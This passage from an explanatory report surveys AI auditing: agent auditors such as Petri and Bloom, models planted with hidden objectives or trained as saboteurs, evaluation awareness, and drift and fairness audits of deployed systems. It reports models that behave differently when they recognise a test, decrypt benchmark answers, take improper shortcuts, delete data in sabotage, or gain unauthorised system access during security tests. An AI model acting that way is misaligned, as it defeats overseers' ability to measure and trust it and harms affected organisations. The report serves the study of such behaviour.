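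Small samples of models can also produce misleading correlations. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising safe records and refusing harmful tasks, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Much of the research on metrics relies on ten models or fewer, so single correlations from such studies should be interpreted cautiously.

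The strongest relationship was between AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. After adjusting for general knowledge, the correlation was 0.72 across 19 models. This is reasonable evidence that both tests capture willingness to help with harmful requests. But AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish refusing a task from failing at it. The small Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, perhaps partly because it is bad at the tasks. An audit that tracked only this score could report a decline in safety when an update had only made the agent more competent.

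## Experiments with AI agents as auditors

Classifiers and model judges score existing text. An auditor who wants to know how a new chatbot reacts to fraud or to a delusional user first needs conversations that involve them, and writing these by hand is slow. An auditing agent is an AI system that plans the audit, writes the scenarios, holds the conversations and reports what it finds. Much of the published work on these agents comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so the auditor and the audited model often come from the same company.

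### How an auditing agent works

Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, uses three models. The target is the model under audit, the auditor runs the conversation, and a judge scores it. An audit goes as follows:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation to test in ordinary language. One seed might make the target an office assistant that comes across evidence of wrongdoing while summarising documents for a meeting.
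2. The auditor fills in the details. It invents the company, makes up the documents and writes the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.
3. The auditor plays the user and the tools. If the target sends an email, the auditor writes the confirmation, and no email goes anywhere. The auditor can also rewind the conversation to try another approach, or write the first words of the target's reply.
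4. The judge scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, and a person reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Anthropic estimates that testing one idea takes a few minutes of hands-on work. Seeds for repeated use take longer. In *Petri 2.0* (2026), the developers say they list possible behaviours, draft seeds, try them on a few models, read the transcripts and revise any seed that the auditor carried out badly.

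Some findings also need a person to follow them up. In early Petri tests, some targets tried to report their organisation's wrongdoing to outsiders, which might look like concern about harm. But when the researchers made the "wrongdoing" harmless, such as a company putting sugar in candy, targets sometimes still tried to report it. They may have been following the pattern of a familiar story, a possibility that counting reports would not have revealed.

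Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe Bloom, a companion tool that measures how often a model shows one particular behaviour. A person describes the behaviour and can add example transcripts. Bloom then drafts scenarios that might provoke the behaviour, acts them out with the target model, and has a judge score each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, often the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues produced tests of four behaviours in a few days and ran them on 16 models, with 300 conversations per model and behaviour, or 19,200 in all.

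The result depends on which model runs the conversations. In one experiment, a model with a planted tendency to become increasingly cheerful scored about 6 points higher than an ordinary model when most agents ran the conversations, but only 1 point higher when GPT-5 did. Changing how much the evaluating model reasoned also reshuffled a ranking of four Claude models by how much they favour themselves (Kendall's W of 0.38), although Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out least biased almost every time.

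Gupta and colleagues also warn that Bloom doesn't suit tests that must change exactly one word between cases. Many fairness tests need this, such as the one using Chilean job applications that differed only in surname. Bloom can be set to use fixed prompts in single-question tests, but then the agent's ability to improvise is no longer an advantage.

### Planting flaws and counting how many the agents find

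Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's flaws, so researchers can't count how many an audit missed. They can, however, plant a flaw and check whether an audit finds it. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model.

In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same puzzle to an agent, which solved it in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to stick to its early ideas, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Another agent held hundreds of conversations at once without being told what to look for, and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. A person still had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

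Agents did better when someone told them what to measure. Anthropic's third agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named, and in 88% of runs the tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Bloom's tests did so for 9 of 10 behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the altered one. These experiments differ in other ways too, but checking for a known behaviour should be easier than guessing which one a model has. This favours continuous auditing, where people set the criteria in advance.

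In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the harder task, guessing the behaviour, on a much larger set of models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used four combinations of training methods, which produced 56 models, and also trained every model not to admit to its behaviour. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. In each attempt it wrote 25,000 tokens (pieces of words) and then named ten possible behaviours, and the attempt succeeded if any of the ten was right.

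An attempt of this size is cheap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the much stronger Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens. At that price, 25,000 output tokens cost $1, not counting the text the agent reads or the target's replies.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
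| Summaries of 50 Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Many replies whose first words the tool had supplied | 51.6% |
| Many messages that the target wrote in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Many plain texts that the target continued outside a chat | 58.0% |

The last three tools use a helper model to send the target many different prompts at once. A model that has learned to withhold information as the assistant may still reveal some of it when it writes the user's turns. An outside auditor can't use these tools if the provider offers only ordinary chat.

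The agent's success rate varied widely between behaviours. With chat alone, it found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. In one group of models, it found the opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. At that rate, a series of ten attempts would miss it about half the time. The agent also rarely detected that a model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Of the 14 behaviours, this one is probably the closest to unfair treatment of groups, and an auditor can miss it by never posing as a member of the favoured group. When the target wrote messages in the user's role, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

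Sheshadri and colleagues describe several typical failures. In two-thirds of the attempts that offered the basic version of the text-continuation tool, agents never used it. When given Petri's summaries, they questioned the target only about a third as often as usual, and many used those questions to follow up ideas from Petri. They also misread good evidence. When the summaries described a model that became more enthusiastic over the conversation, agents mistook this for sycophancy.

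These success rates are generous because an auditor who receives ten guesses about a real model doesn't know which one is right. Every model in the benchmark also had a planted behaviour, so the rates don't measure how often an agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and stronger agents may well do better. In Anthropic's original experiment, three of the four human teams found the hidden objective.

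#### A blind test of a company's own audit

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide it. They added two harmless versions and ran an internal version of Petri on all five, using about 700 seeds to produce about 2,100 transcripts per model. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

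Bowman identified all five models correctly. The agent's own report and the average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the judge had almost always flagged the incriminating transcripts correctly, but averaging the scores hid the evidence. If 10 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 out of 10 for sabotage and the rest score 1, the average rises only from 1 to 1.04. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

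An automatic alarm could respond to the highest scores instead of the average. But one of the harmless models also gave a clearly false report in one transcript, and someone had to decide whether that was sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues write that the averages alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as the publicly released Claude model. This was a single game with one expert auditor, and saboteurs that conceal their actions would be harder to catch.

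### Agent audits in system cards

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A system card is a developer's description of a new model's abilities and risks. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the company's main audit, which consisted of 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. A judge scored each session on roughly 30 dimensions covering safety, honesty, character and possible obstacles to evaluation.

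Anthropic uses the scores to compare its models. The card for Claude Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model to date on this audit. The later card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour.

Scores from different versions of the audit aren't directly comparable. The blind test in January used production settings with about 700 seeds, while the April audit had about 1,150 scenarios. According to *Section 4a*, another part of the same online summary, Anthropic also gave the models real computer tools in an isolated environment for the April audit. If a model's score changed between the two, the model itself might have changed, or it might have behaved differently because the tools were real.

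Anthropic says that even within one version, Petri's scores are mainly meaningful relative to each other, because the share of seeds that could provoke a given behaviour is "largely arbitrary". Adding harmless scenarios would lower every model's average, so a score of 0.15 for misaligned behaviour doesn't mean that a model misbehaves 15% of the time. Companies can still make fair comparisons by running old and new models through the same version, much as researchers can rescore a control set when a toxicity classifier changes. Readers also need to know which seeds an organisation used, because Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current software, lists over 170 built-in seeds, and users can run any subset.

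Anthropic relied less on its own models for the comparisons in *Petri 2.0*. Auditor models from two companies each ran 181 seeds on every target, and judge models from three companies scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as neutral. That makes the tool more independent, but when Anthropic runs it on Claude, the company still chooses the scenarios and decides what to publish. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has made Petri a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research, which is closer to an independent audit.

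### Models that recognise a test

The main objection to these audits is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Researchers first measured this recognition by counting how often models mention being tested. Of the 16 models that Gupta and colleagues tested in 2025, three Claude models and Grok 4 did so repeatedly. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports cases where Opus 4.6 identified the web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

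Counting such remarks misses models that recognise a test without mentioning it, and different counts can give conflicting results. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) that Anthropic found more remarks about tests from Claude Opus 4.8 than from other recent models. Petri's data suggested the opposite, but Anthropic thought Petri was wrong.

Anthropic now also checks a model's internal activity for signs that the model recognises a test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, so readers cannot tell whether the audit's scores are too good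 or too bad.

An experiment on Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative. They come from a few days' work on one task, with a sentence chosen because it seemed especially telling.

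Anthropic tried the opposite with Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. According to the system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), this led to "modest increases" in some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, and had limited effects on other tests. So the distortion in that model was probably small. But the two experiments used different methods, so they don't show that the problem has grown from one model to the next.

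Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

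Developers have responded mainly by making the tests more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. These changes reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But the more realistic scenarios also buried the opportunities for misconduct in ordinary material, where some targets never detected them. A lower rate of misconduct in a realistic test can therefore mean that the model did not detect the opportunity.

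An add-on to Petri 3.0 runs tests with the system prompt and surrounding software that the model has in real use. Researchers can also start from real sessions. In one method, Treutlein and colleagues took a record of a coding session, picked one of the model's turns, and had the model under test write that turn instead. Anthropic used a similar method to test Mythos Preview for destructive actions. Using real sessions removes most of the invented detail, but it covers only situations users have already brought up.

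### What agents add to an audit

Agents make it affordable to test many situations and repeat the tests after every update. They can also read far more than people can. After the security incidents, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Scale doesn't guarantee full coverage, though. An earlier, smaller search with agents had missed a set of transcripts that contained one of the four incidents.

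People still have to define the property precisely, because the agent's model determines whatever the definition leaves open. Gupta and colleagues had several models write questions to test for political bias. GPT-5's questions were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. An auditor who specified only "political bias" and accepted the result would therefore have run a different test depending on which model wrote the questions.

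An agent's audit also doesn't show how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Suppose a model deceives users in 20% of conversations that give it an incentive to and in 1% of others. An audit gives a rate of 10.5% if half its scenarios include the incentive, and 2.9% if a tenth do. If only one real conversation in a thousand includes it, the true rate is about 1%. Bloom's agent also keeps trying to provoke the behaviour until it succeeds or runs out of turns, which few users do.

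## Repeated audits of deployed systems

To learn how long an audit's result stays true, someone has to measure the same system again in the same way.

### The same name, months later

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, on the same questions. One test used 100 sensitive questions that models aren't supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. With a popular jailbreak prompt added, GPT-4 answered 78% in March and 31% in June, but GPT-3.5 still answered 96% in June. By then, an auditor relying on the March results would have underestimated GPT-4's safety and, on the questions without the jailbreak, overestimated GPT-3.5's.

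A language model's answers also vary from run to run, so Chen and colleagues ran some tests twice on the same version. On an opinion survey with 1,506 questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions. Repeating the survey on the same version changed only 2.8% of the answers for March and 7.0% for June, so chance explains at most a small part of the difference.

Some of the other changes depended heavily on how the test worked. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed, against 52% of the March ones. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% because the June version called almost every number composite, and half the numbers in the test were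 prime. On a list of composite numbers alone, it would have scored close to 100%.

A repeated fairness audit can go wrong in the same way. If a new version of the system begins its answers with a caveat and the scoring program reads only the first word, the program may record a change in bias when only the format of the answers has changed.

OpenAI also offered both dated versions at the time, so a customer could have kept using the March version while it remained available. Not all the changes were large. *ChatLog* (2023) is a dataset of ChatGPT's answers to the same questions, with daily records from March 2023. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it recorded on common benchmarks were below 5%.

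*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) found a much larger change in a chatbot whose name stayed the same. A language model played a user sinking into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience, and talked to the chatbot for 20 turns. A judge then scored each reply for harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful ones, such as referring the user to outside support. In August 2025, shortly after its launch, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. By early October the ratio had reversed.

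ChatGPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, so a fault in the test is a less likely explanation, though there were only 14 conversations per model on each date. The other model was called "gpt-5-chat-latest", a name that the provider can point to a new version at any time. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if the product can change the next day. This seems too strong, given that one of their two models hardly changed.

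They also found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, the interface for software developers, as on the ChatGPT website. On the website, it also referred users to outside help 40 times as often. Auditors usually test chatbots through the API because they can automate it, and OpenAI presented its API versions as a way to evaluate the models on the website. An auditor who repeated an API test every night could therefore get a precise record of a product that few members of the public use. Testing the website was slow because research assistants had to copy each message by hand.

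*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) objects that none of these three studies, nor two similar ones, states the smallest change it could have detected. This omission hardly matters when the change is a complete reversal, but it matters a lot when a repeated audit finds no change, since the audit may have been too small to detect one.

### A year of screening start-ups

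*Auditing a Moving Target*, by Mika Facchini of the Technical University of Munich, tested whether an audit of an AI model would still be right a year later if the organisation using the model changed nothing. The example is a hypothetical venture capital fund that uses a language model to screen start-ups.

Each prompt contained a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool and a few facts about its founder. The model returned a decision on whether to invest and, if so, an amount in euros. The founders differed only in name, matching pronouns and university. The 36 names signalled a gender and one of six origins. Three universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua), and three were not (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). This gave 216 founder profiles. Each model evaluated every profile 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per pitch.

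The first audit, on September 14, 2025, covered one model each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. Facchini repeated it exactly a year later, adding a model from Anthropic. He repeated it again five weeks after that, with five more pitches. The study took 13 months and 248,400 calls.

By the second date, three of the four original models were no longer available. Google had shut its model down, Mistral had retired its own, and the company that hosted DeepSeek's model had withdrawn it from the service used for the first audit. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its original name, which included a date that normally indicates a fixed version.

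#### What changed in GPT-4.1

Facchini measured each effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than other founders (d = 0.47). A year later the gap was about €13,000 (d = 0.37). Founders with French names also received more than founders with white American names in 2025 (d = 0.30), but this advantage had disappeared a year later. The penalty for having studied in Britain instead of the US shrank by 79%, and the penalty for having studied in China shrank by 60%.

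A joint test of all nine effects gave p = 0.005, so a difference this large in the overall pattern would rarely arise by chance. It is harder to say which effects changed. Several of the changes, including the one in the elite premium, are statistically significant if every call counts as a separate observation, but 150 calls about the same founder name aren't independent. In a stricter test, Facchini treated the names as the units and corrected for testing nine effects, and no single effect was statistically significant.

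Repeating the test after five weeks helps show how much of the change over the year is noise. GPT-4.1's elite premium rose from 0.37 to 0.38 in those five weeks, about a tenth of its change over the year. But the premium for female founders moved about as much in the five weeks as in the whole year. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, which rules out a change in the test itself.

Facchini could rule out a change of 0.20 or more in the elite premium, but not a change of 0.10. The fund could therefore have kept using the 2025 audit if it only wanted to know whether the premium was substantial, but not if it could tolerate only a small change.

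#### What changed when new models took over

When a fund's model is no longer available, the fund has to switch to another one, usually the provider's successor. This table compares the elite premium in the older models and their successors. The euro figures count a rejected founder as receiving zero.

| Provider | Older model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €13,000 (d = 0.37) | €25,000 (d = 0.34) |
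| Google | €32,100 (d = 0.42) | €21,100 (d = 0.41) |
| DeepSeek | €31,400 (d = 0.24) | €75,100 (d = 0.77) |
| Mistral | €24,100 (d = 0.23) | €19,700 (d = 0.51) |

For OpenAI and Mistral, the two measures moved in opposite directions. Mistral's successor model gave elite founders a smaller bonus in euros, but the bonus was larger relative to the spread because the model's amounts varied much less overall.

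DeepSeek's bias shifted from how much money founders received toward which founders were funded. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. But among funded founders, the elite bonus fell from about €30,400 to €9,400. The total premium more than doubled, yet an audit rule based only on the amounts paid to funded founders would have recorded an improvement of two-thirds.

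Only the OpenAI models were tested on the same day, so the other comparisons reflect both a change of model and a year of elapsed time. DeepSeek's change in the elite premium was also the only one that remained significant after correction for all the comparisons between models and their successors.

#### What changed in five weeks

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 changed between September and October 2026, although its name and the version label in its responses stayed the same. Its elite premium rose from d = 0.71 to 0.88, a change that passed the strict test. In the October run, the first fifth of the calls took 48 minutes and the other four-fifths only 18, so Anthropic may have been serving the model differently. But Facchini retested each model only once and can't say whether the rise was a lasting change or ordinary variation.

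Some apparent drift may well be instability. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a premium of 0.27 in the first half of the September run and 0.42 in the second, but the difference was not significant after correction.

The additional pitches in October showed that the size of the elite premium depended on the start-up, a finding that deserves more attention than Facchini gives it. The premium was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, but in five of the six models the largest premium was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the smallest. By comparison, GPT-4.1 lost about a fifth of its premium in a year. If a fund had audited its model with only one pitch, the result might therefore have been less accurate for other pitches on the same day than for the same pitch a year later. This comparison is rough because every model judged the pitches in the same order, so changes during the run could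 explain some of the variation between pitches.

### Bias that outlasts the evidence for it

Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can make an audit out of date. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider serves it differently, such as with different safety filters, default settings or hardware. Anthropic did this on July 1, 2026, when it brought back Claude Fable 5 with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but a new safety filter. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name. Since October 8, 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but the responses don't indicate the switch.

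An auditor who sees only the outputs can't tell these two kinds of drift apart. The 2025 logs for GPT-4.1 also don't record which version answered. Facchini treats the change as version drift but acknowledges that OpenAI could have substituted another model.

From these results, Facchini builds a theory called evidence anchoring. It starts from two questions: whether a bias belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and whether the organisation that answers for the system also controls when it changes. The argument for rented models then has four steps:

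1. Providers train their models on similar data, which reflect investors' past preference for elite graduates. The models therefore share this preference, and it survives when one replaces another.
2. An audit measures one particular model, so its result expires when the provider changes that model, even if the bias remains.
3. Neither the fund nor a regulator can see from the responses that this has happened, and no provider is bound to announce it.
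4. The fund therefore ends up defending a model it doesn't control with evidence about a model it may no longer be using.

The first step is well supported for elite education. All 16 runs on the original pitch favoured elite founders, across five providers and 13 months. All 16 also favoured women, with effects from d = 0.07 to 0.54. The explanation is less certain, because Facchini did not examine what the models learned from. Not every bias is this durable. GPT-4.1's preference for French names was clearly present in 2025 and gone a year later, so an auditor can't assume that a bias found in one model belongs to the whole class.

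Whether the evidence "expires" depends on the claim in the audit report. "This model favours elite graduates" was still true of GPT-4.1 in 2026 and would have been a good guess about any of the successors, but "this model gives elite graduates €17,000 more" had become wrong. An old audit therefore shows what a system did on a certain date and, if results from other models and dates agree, probably the direction of the bias today. It doesn't show the current size of the bias, and DeepSeek's case shows that the bias may now occur in a different decision. It also doesn't explain the cause, which the auditor would need to know to predict the next change.

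Facchini formed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, and describes those results as consistent with it, not a test of it. Only the analysis of the different pitches followed a plan written in advance. Education isn't a legally protected attribute, and an investor might have sound reasons to value an elite degree, so the main effect isn't necessarily unfair. The findings on gender and origin are closer to what discrimination law covers, but they rest on only three names per gender for each origin, and Facchini didn't check the names with human readers.

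### Systems whose people and content change

The fund's model received the same pitch from the same imaginary founders each time. In real use, the applicants, the staff and the material a system handles also change, sometimes more than the software does.

#### Five years at an employment agency

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined hiring at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. When an employer sends in a vacancy, an agency analyst turns it into search terms and enters them in TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The analyst then picks a shortlist from the profiles it returns. The audit covered about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each linking one candidate to one vacancy.

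Overall, men and women did about equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.93. But for vacancies paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786. This is just below 0.80, a common US benchmark for adverse impact. For full-time jobs the ratio was 0.758. Women had no disadvantage in part-time or low-paid jobs.

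The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also shrank, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The fall in the overall shortlisting rate over the same period, from about 18% to 9%, explains only part of this change, because halving both groups' rates would still have left a gap of more than 3 points. If men and women were equally numerous, the published figures imply an impact ratio of roughly 0.69 in 2017 and 0.87 in 2022. An audit applying the 0.80 benchmark would therefore have flagged the 2017 results but not the 2022 results.

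The figures don't show that the agency became fairer. Galdón-Clavell points out that the candidates and vacancies may have changed instead. The records contain no qualifications or work experience, so an auditor can't check whether the men and women were equally suitable. There is also no record of the analysts' search terms, and TalentClue's ranking method is secret. An auditor therefore can't separate the effect of the software from that of the people using it.

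This was a single analysis of old records, which had the advantage over a series of separate audits that the same definitions applied to every year. However, 24% of the records lack gender, and if the agency recorded it more carefully in some years than in others, part of the trend could come from the missing data. Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the records, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them while cleaning the data. The figures for hires are also uncertain, because the agency doesn't systematically collect results from employers.

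Galdón-Clavell, whose firm Eticas sells audits, recommends that organisations evaluate their systems continuously, with support from independent providers. Readers should allow for that commercial interest, but the numbers still give good reason to doubt that one yearly average would have been enough.

#### Three and a half years on TikTok

The content on a platform changes every day. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier studies of how TikTok chooses videos for its users in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*. They ran automated accounts in pairs. Both accounts scrolled through the feed, but one also liked videos, followed creators or watched certain videos for longer. If their feeds differed more than those of two identical accounts, the extra action had probably influenced the recommendations.

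One of the earlier studies, by Boeker and Urman, found that following a creator had the strongest effect. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated the experiment more than three and a half years later, watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. Feeds had also become more varied. Even when two accounts behaved identically, their feeds were only about 10% similar on average, compared with 35% in the earlier study.

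TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but there are at least two other explanations for the new ranking. The available videos had changed, and nobody could separate the effect of this from that of a new algorithm because the original researchers hadn't released the videos their accounts saw. The test accounts' actions may also have failed to register. Mosnar and colleagues requested the accounts' data from TikTok under European privacy law and found that most of the likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows that ordinary users made on the website were missing too. Following may therefore have seemed to have a "weak" effect only because the website's follow button did nothing. The differences behind the new ranking were also small, often one or two percentage points of similarity.

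The replication took about nine person-months. Parts of the original code were missing, and TikTok's page layout changed several times during the new study. About one video in four was now an advertisement. TikTok banned five of the accounts during the audit and 15 more afterwards. Mosnar and colleagues recommend that auditors publish their code and data so others can repeat the work. Facchini could rule out a change in the prompts only because the files from 2025 still existed.

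### Auditing again by date or by event

An organisation can repeat an audit on a fixed schedule, as yearly audit laws require, or after an event such as a change of model. Facchini argues for repeating audits after events. A fund audited Gemini 3.7 Flash on September 14, 2026, but 24 days later that was no longer the model in use. On a yearly schedule, the fund would have kept the outdated result for another 11 months.

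Audits triggered by an event work only if the organisation finds out about the event. Facchini reviewed the public documents and contracts of five providers and one hosting company. Notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice although their policies specified six. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. OpenAI discloses in its documents that infrastructure changes a few times a year can alter a model's output, but it doesn't give the dates.

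A notice period for changes doesn't help when the provider itself doesn't know that its system has changed. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, mention infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's responses worse for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On three occasions that year, X users received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. The developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third.

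Auditors can watch for changes themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider. Each request was for one token in reply and the probabilities the model had assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate a little around an average, and a lasting shift in the average suggests that something has changed. At GPT-4.1's prices, the hourly requests cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint.

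In just over four months, the researchers found 37 likely changes, so at least four-fifths of the endpoints showed none. Endpoints at Fireworks changed about 2.2 times a year on average, and those at Chutes about 0.8 times. At these rates, an organisation that repeated its fairness audit after every alarm would run it roughly once or twice a year. That isn't much more work than a yearly audit, and each audit would have a specific reason.

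The method has limited reach because only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, return the probabilities. The newer method by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the text of the replies. It looks for prompts on which two different first tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the model changes which one is more likely. The researchers easily found such prompts for most of the 131 endpoints they tried.

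Changing hosts should count as an event too. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, compared samples of replies to a fixed set of prompts over time and found that stability differed substantially between providers hosting the same model. A fund that moves to a cheaper host may therefore get different behaviour from a model with the same name.

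An alarm of this kind shows that the model's output has changed, but not whether it has become more or less fair. New hardware could set it off without affecting any investment decision. It would also have missed the changes in Barcelona if they came from the candidates or the analysts, and Galdón-Clavell found no record of retraining or deliberate intervention that could have triggered an audit. For a system like that, the organisation has to keep measuring the decisions themselves or set a date for the next audit. It can bring that date forward if an alarm on the model goes off, but the absence of an alarm is no reason to postpone the audit.

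## Continuous measurement by the companies that run the systems

A company that runs an AI system can use its logs to count real decisions every day, detect changes that outsiders would have to infer, and sometimes correct a problem while the system is running. Meta's system for housing advertisements, which the company built after the US government sued it, is one of the closest approaches to continuous fairness auditing so far.

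### How Meta adjusts who sees a housing ad

ProPublica reported in 2016 that advertisers could use Facebook to discriminate. Meta has since stopped US housing advertisers from choosing their audience by age, gender or ZIP code. But an ad aimed at everyone can still reach mostly one group, because Meta's software decides who in the audience sees it. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains that ads compete in an auction whenever a user is about to see one, and the ad with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

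total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is a prediction of how likely the user is to click on the ad, or do whatever else the advertiser wants. If men click on a certain ad more often than women, the software will tend to show it to more men, regardless of what the advertiser intended.

The Justice Department filed a lawsuit over Meta's housing ads in June 2022, together with a settlement. Under the US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but had to develop a Variance Reduction System (VRS). The system compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, and the actual audience is everyone who sees this particular ad. Both are counted in impressions, meaning single showings of an ad, so a person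 who sees many ads has more weight. "Variance" here is not the usual statistical quantity:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

For example, an ad might have these figures:

| Group | Share of eligible impressions | Share of this ad's impressions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 68% | 8 |
| Hispanic | 18% | 15% | 3 |
| Black | 15% | 10% | 5 |
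| Other | 7% | 7% | 0 |

The differences add up to 16 points, so the variance is 8%. This is the share of impressions that would have to move to other groups for the two distributions to match.

This ad would pass the settlement's looser threshold of 10%, although Black users got a third fewer impressions than their eligible share. Dividing each group's delivered share by its eligible share gives 0.67 for Black users and 1.13 for white users. The ratio of those two figures is 0.59, below the 0.80 benchmark from employment law. If a group makes up only 8% of eligible impressions, an ad could exclude it completely and still pass, with a variance of 8%.

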